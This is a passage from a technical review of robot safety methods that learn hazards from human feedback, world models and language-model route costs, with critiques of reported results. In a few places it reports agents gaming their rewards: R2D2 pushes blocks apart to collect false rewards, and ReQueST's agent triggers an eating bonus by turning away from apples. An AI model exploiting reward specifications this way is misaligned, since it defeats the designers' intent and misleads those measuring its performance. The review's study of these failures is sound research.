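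Newer systems make the preview easier to judge. *ERUPT* (Ngui, McBeth and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source program for virtual and augmented reality headsets. The user watches a virtual arm carry out the planned motion, adds or moves virtual obstacles, asks for a new plan and sends it to the real robot when satisfied. ERUPT treats virtual obstacles as hard constraints, like Omer and Monteriù's virtual walls, and doesn't learn a cost from the user's changes. Ngui and colleagues suggest extending it to collect feedback for preference learning. *MRHaD* (2025) applies a similar idea to mobile robots. A person wearing a mixed-reality headset draws zones with hand gestures, and the robot's navigation map changes immediately. The person can draw a zone where the stairs are without having to find them on a floor plan.

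### Feedback on imagined motions

BLIND needs someone to check the actual plan before each new motion, while ReQueST collects its feedback before the robot starts work. Reddy and colleagues introduced ReQueST in 2020 with simple 2D tasks and computer-generated feedback. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested it with real people and a first-person camera view.

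In a simulated arena, an agent, a character controlled by software, has to collect three apples. Two are in the open, and the third is behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. In the cliff-edge version, the arena has no walls and the agent can fall off, much as a robot could fall into an open stairwell. In the other version, touching either of two red blocks counts as unsafe. The distance between the blocks determines the reward the environment reports, so an agent could cheat by pushing them apart. Each version comes in three sizes, and the smaller arenas leave less room for error.

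ReQueST first needs a world model, a neural network that predicts what the camera would show after a given series of actions. Twenty contractors spent eight hours each exploring the arenas, with instructions to look at everything from many angles without falling off or touching the blocks. These 160 hours produced about 15,000 recordings of up to 15 seconds each. Training one world model took about two weeks on eight graphics processors.

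The world model then generated 500 clips from random actions, and a contractor drew a curve for each to show how well the agent was doing. The curve was at 0 if no apple was visible and rose towards 10 as the agent approached one. If the agent came too close to the edge or a block, the contractor had to draw −10 immediately, even if there was an apple nearby. The contractor could not use values between 0 and −10, so the curves don't show how much worse one dangerous position is than another.

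A second network learned to predict these values from single images. The software then searched for actions with especially high or low predicted rewards and generated another 200 clips for the contractor to judge. If the network wrongly predicted a high reward for a dangerous view, this search was likely to produce a clip that exposed the mistake. Rahtz and colleagues report that all 700 curves took ten hours of work. At their own estimate of 90 seconds per curve, the work would have taken 17.5 hours, still far less than the world model needed.

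### How the agent uses the learned reward

The trained agent uses MPC. It imagines 128 random action sequences of 100 steps each and scores them by

total = r₁ + 0.99 × r₂ + 0.99² × r₃ + …

where r₁ is the predicted reward after the first step. The agent carries out the first 50 steps of the best sequence, then plans again. A 15-second run took about 15 minutes to compute with 50 machines working in parallel, so a real robot would need a much faster version.

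From the curves alone, the agent would have learned to walk up to an apple and stay there, so the researchers added a bonus of 100 for eating one. An eaten apple disappears from view, so their software gives the bonus when the predicted reward reaches 0.7 and then drops to 0.1 or less within 15 steps. Since the software rescales the curves to between −1 and 1, one bonus is worth as much as 100 steps at the maximum reward, before the discount of 0.99 per step. The researchers chose this relative weight, much as engineers choose λ in a route planner.

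The agent sometimes triggered the bonus by approaching an apple and turning sharply away. Under the published rule, moving from an apple to the edge would also trigger the bonus.

### Falls during training and afterwards

Rahtz and colleagues compared ReQueST with R2D2, a standard reinforcement learning method that learns by trial and error in the arena. In the cliff-edge version, R2D2 learned to eat all three apples, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times before it learned to avoid the edge. ReQueST had 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events and ate two apples on average. An agent that moved at random ate one apple and fell in about half its runs.

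All of ReQueST's falls during training were caused by contractors' mistakes while they explored the arena. The researchers had not tried hard to prevent these mistakes and suggest that incentives for careful driving could bring the number close to zero. In a real building, though, each such mistake would send a robot down the stairs.

The world model could have learned what an accident looks like from the recordings of these falls. To test whether the agent's safety depended on this, the researchers removed every recording with an unsafe event, trained a new world model and collected new curves. The new agent was about as safe as before. The world model only needed to show the approach to the edge, because the contractors marked that approach as bad.

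When the arenas contained blocks, R2D2 mostly pushed them around to obtain false rewards, and only ReQueST could do the task. ReQueST touched the blocks more often than it had fallen off the edge, especially in the small arenas, where the blocks were hard to avoid.

Feedback beyond about 250 curves brought little further improvement. When contractors could label moments only as good, unsafe or neutral, the agent barely managed to eat one apple, partly because only about ten of the 500 random clips showed an apple being eaten.

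The claim that ReQueST can avoid trial and error has a gap. The researchers found that a reward network's accuracy on test data poorly predicted how well the agent would perform. They chose the network's settings by running agents in the arena itself, which they acknowledge would not be possible with a real hazard.

### What the world model has to show

ReQueST can teach an agent about a hazard only if the world model can generate a recognisable picture of it. In the clips, apples sometimes flickered in and out of view, and long sequences could degrade into a jumble of colours. If the red blocks were outside the first image, the world model generated blocks in arbitrary places, so the researchers started the agent facing the centre of the arena. A robot approaching a blind corner can't choose its starting view this way, so its world model would have to generate the far side without an image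 of it.

There also has to be a visible stage between safe and unsafe. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor, where the cup is safe until the gripper opens. Stairs are easier because a robot crosses a strip of floor before it reaches the top step. Some people can drive the robot near that strip to record it, and others can mark the strip as dangerous in the clips. A skid that starts a metre from the edge would give much less warning.

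### Driving inside the learned simulator

A successor called DROPJ lets a person explore the world model directly. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, tested it in a car-racing game where leaving the road counts as unsafe. They trained the world model on 600 recorded drives, which were mostly safe but included some deliberate mistakes. A user then drove a car inside the world model with the arrow keys, sometimes onto the grass. Ten of these drives took five minutes in total. In the same game, ReQueST's search took over three minutes to generate each 50-step clip, or about four hours for the 75 clips used for its best model.

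The user then compares pairs of short clips from the imaginary drives. For each pair, they say whether each clip is safe, and choose the better one only if both are. The software turns the answer into a target probability for a logistic choice model:

| Answer | Target probability that the first clip is better | Best-fitting difference in total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first clip is safe | 1 | no upper limit |
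| Both are safe, and the first is better | 0.75 | ln(0.75 / 0.25) = 1.1 |
| Both are safe and equally good, or both are unsafe | 0.5 | 0 |

The target of 0.75 limits the reward the network should assign to a preference for faster driving. With a target of 1, training keeps pushing the rewards for the two clips further apart. The network learns nothing about which hazard is worse from a pair in which both clips are unsafe. For a harder version of the game with potholes and other cars, the researchers gave each type of hazard its own target. When they lowered the target for potholes from 1 to 0.95 and kept the target for grass at 1, the car almost never left the road but hit more potholes.

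After 500 comparisons, the car spent significantly less time on the grass than with ordinary preferences, but it scored lower because it slowed down for turns. The safety questions added only about half a second per comparison. Two annotators both skipped 172 of 600 pairs, in some cases because the world model had produced garbled images. Changing the colour of either the road or the grass did little harm, but changing both made the car drive much worse. Kazantzidis and colleagues have not yet tried DROPJ on a physical robot, but they name laboratory navigation as a possible next step.

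### World models on real robots

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) uses a world model to stop a real robot from spilling an open bag of sweets. A safety filter uses the model to predict whether each proposed action would lead to a spill, and replaces any that would. The researchers labelled failures by hand in 1,300 recordings, 150 of which were demonstrations that spilled sweets. Collecting 150 falls down a staircase would be far more expensive, so a filter for stairs would probably have to learn from near misses or a conventional simulator. *When World Models Lie* (2026) used a simulator for one of its tests, with 1,286 failures among 3,000 recordings. Its filter adjusts its estimate of danger when the world model's predictions turn out to be wrong.

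A world model may also lack the information it needs to recognise a hazard. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, tested this with a task much like BLIND's stove. A robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72 °C. With a world model trained on colour images alone, the safety filter failed to prevent overheating in 85% of 20 trials. With an added infrared camera, it prevented overheating every time. BLIND could work without a heat sensor because the person judging the motion knew where the danger was.

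In another test, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that might contain rice. The colour camera could detect a spill but not whether the bottle was full beforehand. The world model rated a spill as unlikely for more than half of the motions that caused one. The loose bricks that Knightscope blamed for its robot's fall may have been a similar hazard, with no visible sign of danger until the wheels slipped.

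Kim and colleagues improved safety by using the extra sensor only during training, but this also increased unnecessary caution. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) gives a way to calculate the minimum amount of unnecessary caution. Suppose a robot has recorded 1,000 safe movements, and the world model's internal description cannot distinguish 200 of them from movements that ended in a fall. A filter that relies on this description and blocks every recorded fall must also block at least those 200 movements, or 20% of the safe ones.

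## One penalty function learned from several kinds of feedback

BLIND accepts only good and bad labels for parts of a motion, and the Waterloo planners learn either from choices or from corrections. A person might be willing to correct a robot by hand when it is near a fragile vase but prefer to click "yes" or "no" during a routine trip. *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback* (Anand et al., 2026) describes adaptive feedback selection (AFS), a method that chooses among six kinds of feedback and combines the answers into a single penalty function.

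Anand and colleagues' running example is a robot arm that carries a block to a bin by the shortest path. The arm can hit a cardboard box or a glass bowl on the way, because its reward function covers only the delivery. They call this damage a negative side effect, which they define as an "immediate, undesired, unmodeled" effect of the robot's actions on its environment.

A fall down a staircase doesn't quite fit this definition. The method assumes that the robot lacks only details unrelated to its task. An unmapped staircase breaks this assumption, because a robot that falls down the stairs doesn't complete its delivery. The method could still learn a penalty for the floor near the stairs, but the researchers tested it only on grass, puddles, vases, marked hazard zones, objects on a table and the cars in the Atari game *Freeway*.

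### Adding the penalty to the task

AFS leaves the robot's original reward function in place and adds a learned penalty:

R(s, a) = θ₁ × (task reward) + θ₂ × (learned penalty)

where s is the state, such as the robot's position and the type of ground there, and a is the action it takes. Engineers fix the weights θ₁ and θ₂ in advance to set the balance between finishing the task and avoiding side effects. The learned penalty is 0 for an action with no side effect, −5 for a mild one and −10 for a severe one.

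In the simulations, both weights were 1 and each move had a cost of 1, so the penalty weight λ was effectively 5 for mild side effects and 10 for severe ones. On a grid with 1 m cells, the direct route in the staircase example has three moves beside the stairs. If all three are labeled severe, the route has a total cost of 10 + 3 × 10 = 40, and the robot takes the 14 m detour. With θ₂ = 0.1, the total would be only 13, and the robot would drive past the stairs even though all three labels were correct.

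The labels apply to actions as well as places. A move towards a stairwell can have the severe label while a move away from it has none. A costmap with one number per cell can't represent that difference.

In all three simulations, a move succeeded only 80% of the time. The software therefore computes a policy, which gives the best action in every state, instead of a single route.

### What each kind of answer reveals

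AFS converts every answer into one of the three severity labels. An action the person accepts gets the label "none", and one they reject gets "severe" unless they also state how bad it is.

| Format | What the person does | What the software records | Possible errors and gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Says yes or no to a randomly chosen action | Yes: none. No: severe | A mild side effect counts as severe |
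| Annotated approval | Also states the severity of a rejected action | The stated severity | Other actions remain unjudged |
| Corrections | Watches the robot and replaces an unacceptable action | Replacement: none. All other actions in that state: severe | Other safe actions count as severe |
| Annotated corrections | Also states the severity of the robot's action | The stated severity for that action | The severity of untried actions remains unknown |
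| Rank | Picks the safer of two randomly chosen actions | Chosen action: none. Other action: severe | Two equally safe actions get opposite labels |
| Demonstration mismatch | Shows a safe action, which the software compares with the robot's own choice | Match: none. Mismatch: severe | A different but equally safe action counts as severe |

Anand and colleagues illustrate the problem with plain approval using a state that has four possible actions. The software records each action's side effect as 0 (none), 1 (mild) or 2 (severe). In one round, a person uses the annotated format to label the third action's side effect mild, so the record is [0, 0, 1, 0]. In the next round, the person can only approve or disapprove of the first action in a similar state, and disapproves. Disapproval can't indicate that a side effect is mild, so the software records [2, 0, 0, 0], even if the arm would only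 have bumped the cardboard box.

This mistake doubles the penalty from 5 to 10. If avoiding the box takes seven extra moves, the mistake makes the robot take the detour instead of bumping the box. This wastes some time but does no damage.

Errors in the other direction are more serious. Suppose one action takes the robot over the top step and the other into a glass panel. A person ranking them must still pick one, and the software records that one as harmless. Corrections have the same weakness. If every available action causes damage, the person demonstrates the least harmful one, and it gets the label "none". The pairwise route choices in the Waterloo studies avoid this problem because they record only which option is better.

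*Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024), an earlier version of the work, used simulated feedback to compare the formats individually and in pairs. Corrections reduced side effects with the least feedback, but they require someone to supervise the robot constantly. Approval needed many more answers. Annotated approval performed about the same as plain approval, so the extra information about severity seems to have made little difference on its own. Approval, annotated approval and ranking all did considerably better when combined with corrections.

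The best order of feedback formats also depended on the task. Demonstration mismatch worked better before corrections when the task was to push a box, but after them when the task was to avoid breaking vases. Engineers would rarely know the best order in advance, which is the main argument for letting software choose the format as it learns.

### Extending the labels to other places

People can judge only a small share of the possible states and actions. AFS therefore trains a random forest, a collection of decision trees that each predict a label, to extend people's judgments to the rest. The forest bases its predictions on features of each state, which in the simulated city are the type of surface (concrete or grass) and whether there is a puddle. Once people have labelled some grassy places, the forest can predict a penalty for grass anywhere on the map.

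The simulated tasks make this step easy. According to Anand and Saisubramanian, the city has only three combinations of features. Each matches a different severity label, because driving on concrete has no side effect, driving on dry grass has a mild one and driving through a puddle on grass has a severe one. The vase task also has three combinations. Breaking a vase is mild on a carpet and severe on a hard floor, and the third combination has no vase. In principle, one correct severity label for each combination would be enough to learn the whole penalty function.

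### Choosing where to ask

The software first uses K-means, a standard method for grouping similar items, to divide the states into clusters with similar features. It then asks more questions in clusters where people's answers differ most from the forest's earlier predictions. It measures the difference with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(p ‖ q) = sum over labels of p × ln(p / q)

where p is the share of actions with each label in the feedback and q is the share with that label in the forest's prediction. The divergence is zero if the shares are the same, and it is large if a label that the forest considered unlikely turns out to be common.

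In the example with four actions, the forest first predicted that all of them were harmless, so q = (1, 0, 0) for none, mild and severe. After the disapproval, p = (0.75, 0, 0.25). The divergence is then infinite because the formula divides by zero, so the software has to replace the zeros in q with small numbers. If q = (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), the divergence is 0.60. After retraining, the forest predicts [2, 0, 1, 0], so q = (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) and the divergence falls to 0.30.

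Each cluster receives a share of the next batch of questions in proportion to its average divergence. Suppose three clusters have divergences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and the batch covers ten states. Rounding down gives the clusters five, three and one states, and the remaining state goes to the first cluster. Every cluster gets at least one, so the software keeps checking kinds of places that have caused no trouble so far. It picks states at random within each cluster. Anand and colleagues call the selected states "critical".

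The shares in this formula don't record which action has which label. If people say that only a move to the left is dangerous, and the forest predicts that only a move to the right is, both sets of shares are (0.75, 0, 0.25) and the divergence is zero. The forest could therefore predict the danger on the wrong side of a robot beside an open staircase, and the software would not direct more questions there. The formula in the 2024 version summed over actions instead of labels.

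### Choosing how to ask

The software then picks one format for the whole batch. Before learning begins, it needs two numbers for each format: the probability ψ that the person will answer and the effort C that an answer takes. An expert can set them, or the software can learn them from the user. It chooses the format with the highest value of

score = ψ / (V × C) + √(ln t / n)

where V is the average divergence after training on the last answers in that format, t is the number of the current round and n is how often the person has answered in that format. A small constant added to n prevents division by zero. The second term favours formats that the software has seldom used, so that it doesn't settle on one too early.

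Anand and colleagues call V the information gain and write that the software looks for the format that maximises it, but the published formula divides by V. If two formats have the same effort and probability of an answer, the first term is three times as high for V = 0.1 as for V = 0.3. Dividing by V makes some sense, because V is calculated after training and so measures how much the forest still gets wrong. The formula favours formats that the forest has learned well from, which is different from favouring the answers that would change its predictions most.

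If the person answers, the software updates its record, retrains the forest and recalculates V. It deducts the effort C from a fixed budget whether or not the person answers. The process ends when the budget runs out or the divergence in every state falls below a threshold.

A low divergence shows that the forest's predictions match the record, but the record may be incomplete. If nobody has been asked about a dangerous action, it could count as harmless in both the record and the predictions, and it would then add nothing to the divergence. Engineers who use this stopping rule near stairs would need another way to check that the questions covered every type of hazard.

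### Fewer side effects, longer routes

Anand and colleagues first tested AFS in three simulated tasks. In the city task, the robot had to find a short route across concrete, grass and puddles. In the vase task, it had to reach a goal quickly without breaking vases. Some side effects were unavoidable in both. In the third task, the robot pushed a box past hazard zones to a goal, and could prevent side effects by wrapping the box at a cost of 1. Wrapping the box is similar to slowing down at a blind corner instead of taking another route.

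The researchers compared AFS with a robot that ignored side effects, an oracle that had the true penalties from the start, and reward inference, an earlier method that chooses formats by estimating how reliably the person answers. They also tested three simpler methods. One used the format that took the person the least effort, another used the format most likely to get an answer, and the third applied AFS to randomly chosen states. Over 100 trials per task, AFS had side-effect penalties similar to or lower than those of the other learning methods.

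The robot often paid for this with a longer trip. Anand and colleagues give the average cost of completing each task with a feedback budget of 400:

| Method | City | Vases | Box pushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore side effects | 36.1 | 36.0 | 39.8 |
| Reward inference | 40.1 | 37.4 | 42.2 |
| AFS | 64.8 | 52.7 | 48.3 |
| Oracle | 51.4 | 54.5 | 44.6 |

In the city, planning with perfect knowledge of the penalties (the oracle) added about 15 to the cost of the trip, while AFS added about 29. Anand and colleagues write that AFS does not substantially affect task performance, which is hard to reconcile with a 79% increase. The increase may have occurred because the software recorded too many mild or harmless actions as severe, but the researchers didn't test this. In the vase and box tasks, the results for AFS and the oracle were within the reported margins of error.

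They also ran AFS with the divergence threshold instead of the full budget, and it stopped earlier with comparable side-effect penalties. A simulated person gave all the answers in these tests. Under the published formula, this person never picks an unsafe action when a safe one exists, and prefers the better safe actions, much as in the logistic choice model.

### Testing AFS with people

Twelve people took part in a pilot study with a simulated agent on a grid. They reported that the questions from AFS were intelligent and concerned important states, and that the agent's performance improved. Anand and colleagues put the detailed results in a supplement and used the pilot mainly to design a study with a physical robot.

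In the main study, 30 people aged 18 to 72 taught a seven-joint Kinova Gen3 arm to deliver a soft toy and a rigid box to separate bins. Obstacles stood on a table that the researchers had divided into cells with tape. Hitting a fragile object with the box counted as severe. Hitting a fragile object with the toy or a sturdy object with the box counted as mild.

The participants first practised four feedback formats: approval, corrections, ranking and demonstration mismatch. They answered four sample questions in each, then rated how likely they were to respond in that format and how much effort it took. They watched short simulations on a screen for approval and ranking, and moved the real robot arm by hand for corrections and demonstrations.

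The study left out both annotated formats, so participants could not label a side effect as mild. Under the published rules, every rejected action was labeled severe. The results therefore show how well the robot learned to avoid damage, but not whether it could learn to accept minor damage to prevent something worse.

Each participant then trained the robot with four methods, in varying order, during a session of about an hour. The methods were AFS, reward inference, AFS with randomly chosen states, and AFS with demonstration mismatch as the only feedback format. After each round of training, the robot carried out the task and the participant rated the method.

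| Method | Average penalty | Workload (1–7) | Robot's competence (1–9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFS | 3.83 | 2.34 | 7.04 |
| Reward inference | 5.00 | 2.64 | 6.68 |
| AFS, demonstrations only | 10.50 | 2.56 | 5.88 |
| AFS, random states | 11.55 | 2.26 | 5.88 |

The average penalty was roughly three times as high with random states or a single format as with full AFS, which chooses both the states and the format. AFS's advantage over reward inference is much less certain, because the difference of 1.17 is slightly smaller than the standard error of AFS's average (1.21), and Anand and colleagues report no significance test for the penalties.

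Reward inference was more consistent than AFS, though its average penalty was higher. Its standard error was zero, so the penalty was 5 for every participant, the equivalent of one mild side effect. For AFS, a standard error of 1.21 across 30 people implies a standard deviation of about 6.6. With an average of 3.83, this is possible only if at least one robot trained with AFS had a penalty of about 15 or more, compared with 5 for reward inference. If the hazard were a staircase, the worst result might matter more than the average.

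Participants rated the workload as low for all four methods. The only significant difference was between reward inference and AFS with random states, so the study doesn't show that full AFS was easier than any of the alternatives. Among the feedback formats, they rated approval as significantly less work than demonstration mismatch (2.11 against 2.62), and no other pair differed significantly.

Participants rated the robot as significantly more competent after full AFS than after either restricted version, but not significantly more competent than after reward inference. Anand and colleagues report that trust in the robot's ability to act safely increased after training with AFS, but they give no average scores or significance test.

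The researchers also asked participants whether the software had chosen the right states and formats. AFS scored 3.14 for states and 3.79 for formats on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers interpret these scores as a sign that people found the questions relevant, but both are below the midpoint of 4. The four methods' ratings did not differ significantly. Participants could see that the robot had improved without being convinced that it had asked about the most important places.

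### Accurate answers and useful features

AFS assumes that any feedback it receives is immediate and accurate. It accounts for missing answers through the probability ψ, but not for wrong ones. If someone approves a dangerous action, the software records it as harmless, and the forest can extend the mistake to similar places. Correct answers may outweigh the mistake, but a rare hazard may have only one or two. *Multi-Channel Interactive Reinforcement Learning for Sequential Tasks* (2020) points out that real users can differ significantly from simulated ones, and describes a robot that can question a user's input.

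People in the Kinova arm study had unusually good conditions for giving accurate answers. They could see the whole table, and their instructions included examples of safe and damaging motions, which the researchers had added after an earlier trial with ten people. Someone judging a delivery route may have neither a full view nor such examples. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that biased feedback can mislead the robot, and they leave correcting such biases to future work.

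The requirement for immediate feedback also excludes complaints that arrive after a robot's trip, unless someone can match each complaint to the action that caused it. The definition of a side effect entirely excludes delayed harm, such as when a robot leaves a box near a corner and someone stumbles over it an hour later.

A robot can't learn an accurate penalty function, even from perfect answers, if its features don't distinguish safe places from dangerous ones. In the Kinova study, the robot's description of each state included whether there was an obstacle and whether it was fragile, so the robot already had the information that determined the severity. A robot in a real building may not have that information.

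Suppose the forest has only the two features from the simulated city, and people judge 20 moves across a concrete floor. They correctly label 18 as harmless and two, beside an open staircase, as severe. All 20 have the same features, so the forest has to give them the same prediction. It would probably call them all harmless, and the robot would keep driving past the stairs. If most of the judged moves had been near the stairs, the forest might instead penalise every concrete floor in the building.

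Asking more questions would not solve this. The contradictory answers would keep the divergence high and could alert an engineer to the missing feature, but the software would respond by asking more questions about concrete. Adding the robot's coordinates would let the forest learn about this staircase, but not about the next one. Adding the distance to the nearest drop would let it learn about both, but the robot would need a sensor that detects drops or a map that marks them.

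## Safety instructions turned into route costs by a language model

AFS could not learn about the staircase because its features did not distinguish that stretch of floor from any other. Large language models learn from text that includes plenty about stairs, wet floors and hospital corridors. A person can therefore state a concern in a sentence, or say only "carefully", and the model infers which places the concern applies to. In LLM A\* (2023), an early system, the language model did the search itself while a person commented on intermediate results. The later systems below leave the search to a conventional planner and use the model to set its costs.

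### From an instruction to a ranking of places

Endo, Honda and Yonetani (2026), in *Commonsense-Grounded Path Planning from Abstract Instructions*, describe a planner called commonsense ranked search (CoRS). It starts with a map, an instruction and overhead camera images of marked regions, such as a wet aisle or a checkout queue. It then works in five steps:

1. A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, writes a neutral description of each region.
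2. A language model reads the instruction and one description, and answers whether the region is worth a detour. The possible answers are "detour", "cross" and "none", which means that the description gives no basis for a judgement.
3. The language model reads the instruction and two descriptions, and answers which region the robot should avoid more, or that they tie.
4. A sorting algorithm uses these answers to rank the regions. Route length has its own place in the ranking. Regions marked "detour" or "none" go above it, and regions marked "cross" go below it.
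5. A\* finds the route with the lowest cost under this ranking.

The cost of a route is a list of numbers. One entry is the length of the whole route, and each of the others is the distance travelled inside a particular region. The planner compares two routes by their top-ranked entries first and uses the next entries only if those are equal.

Suppose the only region is the 3 m strip beside the open staircase. If the model answers "detour", the direct route costs (3, 10) and the 14 m detour costs (0, 14), so the planner chooses the detour. If the model answers "cross", length comes first, the costs are (10, 3) and (14, 0), and the robot drives past the stairs. A 140 m detour would not change either result, because the questions given to the model don't include the detour's length. Answering "detour" therefore has the same effect as an infinite penalty weight λ, and answering "cross" has the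 same effect as no penalty. If every route crosses a region ranked above length, the planner still returns a route, and crosses as little of the worst region as possible.

The ranking depends on the instruction. In one example, a robot told that it carries a full tray avoids a wet floor above all, while a robot told that it makes noise avoids a resting person. In both cases, avoiding a floor sticker matters less than keeping the route short.

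The model's answers can also contradict each other. It might rate the sticker as more important to avoid than the wet floor, yet output "cross" for the sticker and "detour" for the floor. The ranking then depends on which pairs the sorting algorithm compares. Endo and colleagues fix the algorithm's random seed, which keeps the order of questions the same but doesn't resolve the contradiction.

### Comparisons against scores

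A simpler method is to have the model score each region from 1 to 5. In the version that Endo and colleagues used for comparison, a score of s multiplies the length inside the region by

6^((s − 3) / 2)

A score of 3 leaves the length unchanged, a score of 4 multiplies it by about 2.4, and a score of 5 multiplies it by 6. In the staircase example, a score of 4 raises the cost of the direct route to about 14.3, just enough to make the robot take the detour.

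The language model gave the hazards high, similar scores. If a wet floor and a worker on a ladder both get a 4, the planner takes the shorter route, even if that means passing under the worker. Asking the model which hazard is worse forces it to distinguish between them.

The tests took place in a simulated supermarket, restaurant and hospital, with one to three regions in each arrangement. An image generator added the situations to the camera views. Some instructions stated only the task, others added a word such as "safely", and the most detailed named the behaviour wanted in each situation. The researchers themselves decided which route was right in each of the 1,350 problems. The table gives averages over the three buildings.

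| Planner | Matched the right behaviour | Crossed a critical region | Took a needless detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 37% | 72% | 0% |
| Avoid every region | 44% | 25% | 67% |
| Model writes the route | 38% | 58% | 17% |
| Model picks one of three routes | 60% | 37% | 4% |
| Model scores each region | 67% | 11% | 52% |
| CoRS | 79% | 2% | 38% |

Critical regions are areas the robot must never cross, such as the floor around an infant. When the language model wrote the route itself, 67% of its routes were invalid, and the software used the shortest path instead.

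CoRS had the best match and almost never crossed a critical region. The paper also claims far fewer needless detours than other planners based on language models, but the table supports this only for the scoring method.

Many of CoRS's errors were in deciding whether to make a detour. A planner that used the researchers' own ranking of the regions, but always ranked route length as least important, matched the right behaviour in only 67% of problems. Replacing the small model that made the judgements, Claude Haiku 4.5, with the larger Claude Opus 5 raised agreement with the researchers' pairwise rankings from 76% to 90%. But the overall match fell from 79% to 76%, because Opus 5 made the robot avoid 91% of the regions. In one case, it treated a dry floor with a cleaning sign as if it had a film of water too thin to see, and chose a route twice as long.

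Better descriptions helped much more. When the language model was given the text the researchers had used to generate the images, the match rose to 95% and needless detours fell to 6%. The descriptions written from the images had mentioned the cleaning sign but not the dry tiles, or a group of shoppers but not the gaps between them.

### Finding hazards in the robot's own view

CoRS needs someone to mark the regions first. In *Language as Cost* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o instead lists the hazards in each image from the robot's camera. These can include corners, blind spots, slippery floors and a closed door that someone might step through. A smaller model, GPT-4o mini, gives each hazard an "anxiety score" from 1 to 3.

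Another network outlines the named objects in the image, and the software uses depth data to place them on the map. It spreads each score over the surrounding cells with a bell-shaped curve, and each cell keeps the higher of its hazard cost and its obstacle cost. Oh and colleagues report that this method led to more successful runs and fewer encounters with hazards than planners that only react to obstacles.

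This system is one of the few that treat a blind corner as a danger in itself. However, each round of model queries takes about four seconds, so a robot moving at 1 m/s could reach the corner before the models identify it. Using depth to place hazards also has the same weakness near stairwells and glass as Kumar and Sandhan's beware list.

### A warning on a construction site

A building information model already lists objects by name. Amani and Akhavian (2024), in *Safe and Trustworthy Robot Pathfinding with BIM, MHA\*, and NLP*, gave these names to GPT-3.5 Turbo, now an old model, and asked how dangerous each object was on a scale from 0 to 1. A wall got 0.2, a chair 0.5, another robot 0.8 and a grinder 0.9. Each object then adds

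danger coefficient × exp(−distance)

to the hazard value of the points around it.

In one test, the average distance to obstacles rose from 0.34 m on the shortest route to 0.63 m with the language model, and the path length rose from 4.29 to 4.61. Most of the increase in distance did not depend on the language model, because using the same coefficient for every object and some smoothing already gave an average of 0.58 m without lengthening the path.

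The user's own words come in with *Bayesian BIM-Guided Construction Robot Navigation with NLP Safety Prompts in Dynamic Environments* (Amani and Akhavian, 2025). The researchers compared two extreme prompts from a single starting point:

| Prompt | Path length | Smallest distance to an obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| None (shortest path) | 3.286 m | 0.40 m |
| The environment is "incredibly safe" | 3.288 m | 0.43 m |
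| The environment is "incredibly dangerous" | 3.922 m | 0.60 m |

The warning added 64 cm to the path and 20 cm to the smallest clearance. To get this effect, the language model gives each object a second coefficient in the light of the prompt, and the software combines it with the first using Bayes' rule:

updated = (first × second) / (first × second + x × (1 − first))

where x is the probability of the same prompt if the object were not dangerous.

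The published coefficients don't explain the longer path. After the "dangerous" prompt, a chainsaw had a first coefficient of 0.9 and a second of 1. Since x cannot exceed 1, the updated value should be at least 0.9, but the paper gives 0.59, which is lower than the 0.90 it gives after the "safe" prompt. Of the five objects listed, only the chair had a higher value after the "dangerous" prompt than after the "safe" one. Amani and Akhavian allow the denominator to be a constant that engineers tune, which may account for the odd values.

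GPT-3.5 Turbo was also inconsistent. Over 100 repetitions, the chainsaw's average coefficient was 0.74 without a prompt (standard deviation 0.17) and 0.75 with a warning (standard deviation 0.19). The coefficient therefore varied far more between repetitions than the warning changed its average. The researchers recommend newer models for this reason.

### Rewriting the cost but not the constraints

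*Hey Robot!* (Martinez-Baselga, de Groot and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o mini to rewrite the cost function of an MPC planner while the robot drives. The language model first checks whether the current cost function can satisfy the user's request. "Be faster" needs only new settings, while "follow the closest human" needs a new cost term, which the language model writes as code.

Because language models handle numbers unreliably, the model rates the importance of each cost term from 0 to 10, and the software calculates

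weight = rating / average rating

Ratings of 8, 6 and 4 become weights of 1.33, 1 and 0.67. The model directly sets quantities with a physical meaning, such as speed or a safe distance.

Fixed collision constraints prevent the robot from overlapping with a person's predicted position or a known obstacle, whatever the cost function rewards. This matters because the language model can write a cost that rewards the opposite of what was asked. In one of ten attempts to write a cost for staying as far as possible from the nearest person, it rewarded getting closer. But the constraints cover only known people and obstacles, so they would not stop the robot at an unmapped staircase.

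The researchers ran ten simulations for each of six instructions in a corridor with pedestrians. None led to a collision. Five of the instructions show how differently the model interpreted safety:

| Added instruction | Duration | Smallest distance to a person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1 s | 0.22 m |
| Drive carefully | 24.1 s | 0.15 m |
| You are in a hospital | 23.6 s | 0.25 m |
| You are in a factory without humans | 13.8 s | 0.33 m |
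| Keep at least 1.5 m from pedestrians | 19.8 s | 1.16 m |

The instruction "Drive carefully" slowed the robot but brought it closer to people than it came with no added instruction. The robot kept more distance only when the user asked for it, and even then it came 34 cm closer than requested, because the planner could trade the distance cost against other costs. A mistake in one of the cost terms that the model wrote may also have contributed. The term compares the square of the distance with the requested value, so a request for 1.5 m would correspond to only √1.5, or about 1.22 m.

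Martinez-Baselga and colleagues also demonstrated the system on a real robot among four pedestrians. New settings took about 3 s to apply and a new cost function about 7 s. They have not yet tested it with non-expert users.

### Plans that work but are dangerous

Fixed constraints catch only the dangers that engineers have anticipated. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models notice dangers that nobody has pointed out. Its benchmark, DESPITE, has 12,279 tasks written in a formal planning language. Each task lists the robot's possible actions, its goal and facts about the situation, such as a child being near the table. The model has to write a sequence of actions.

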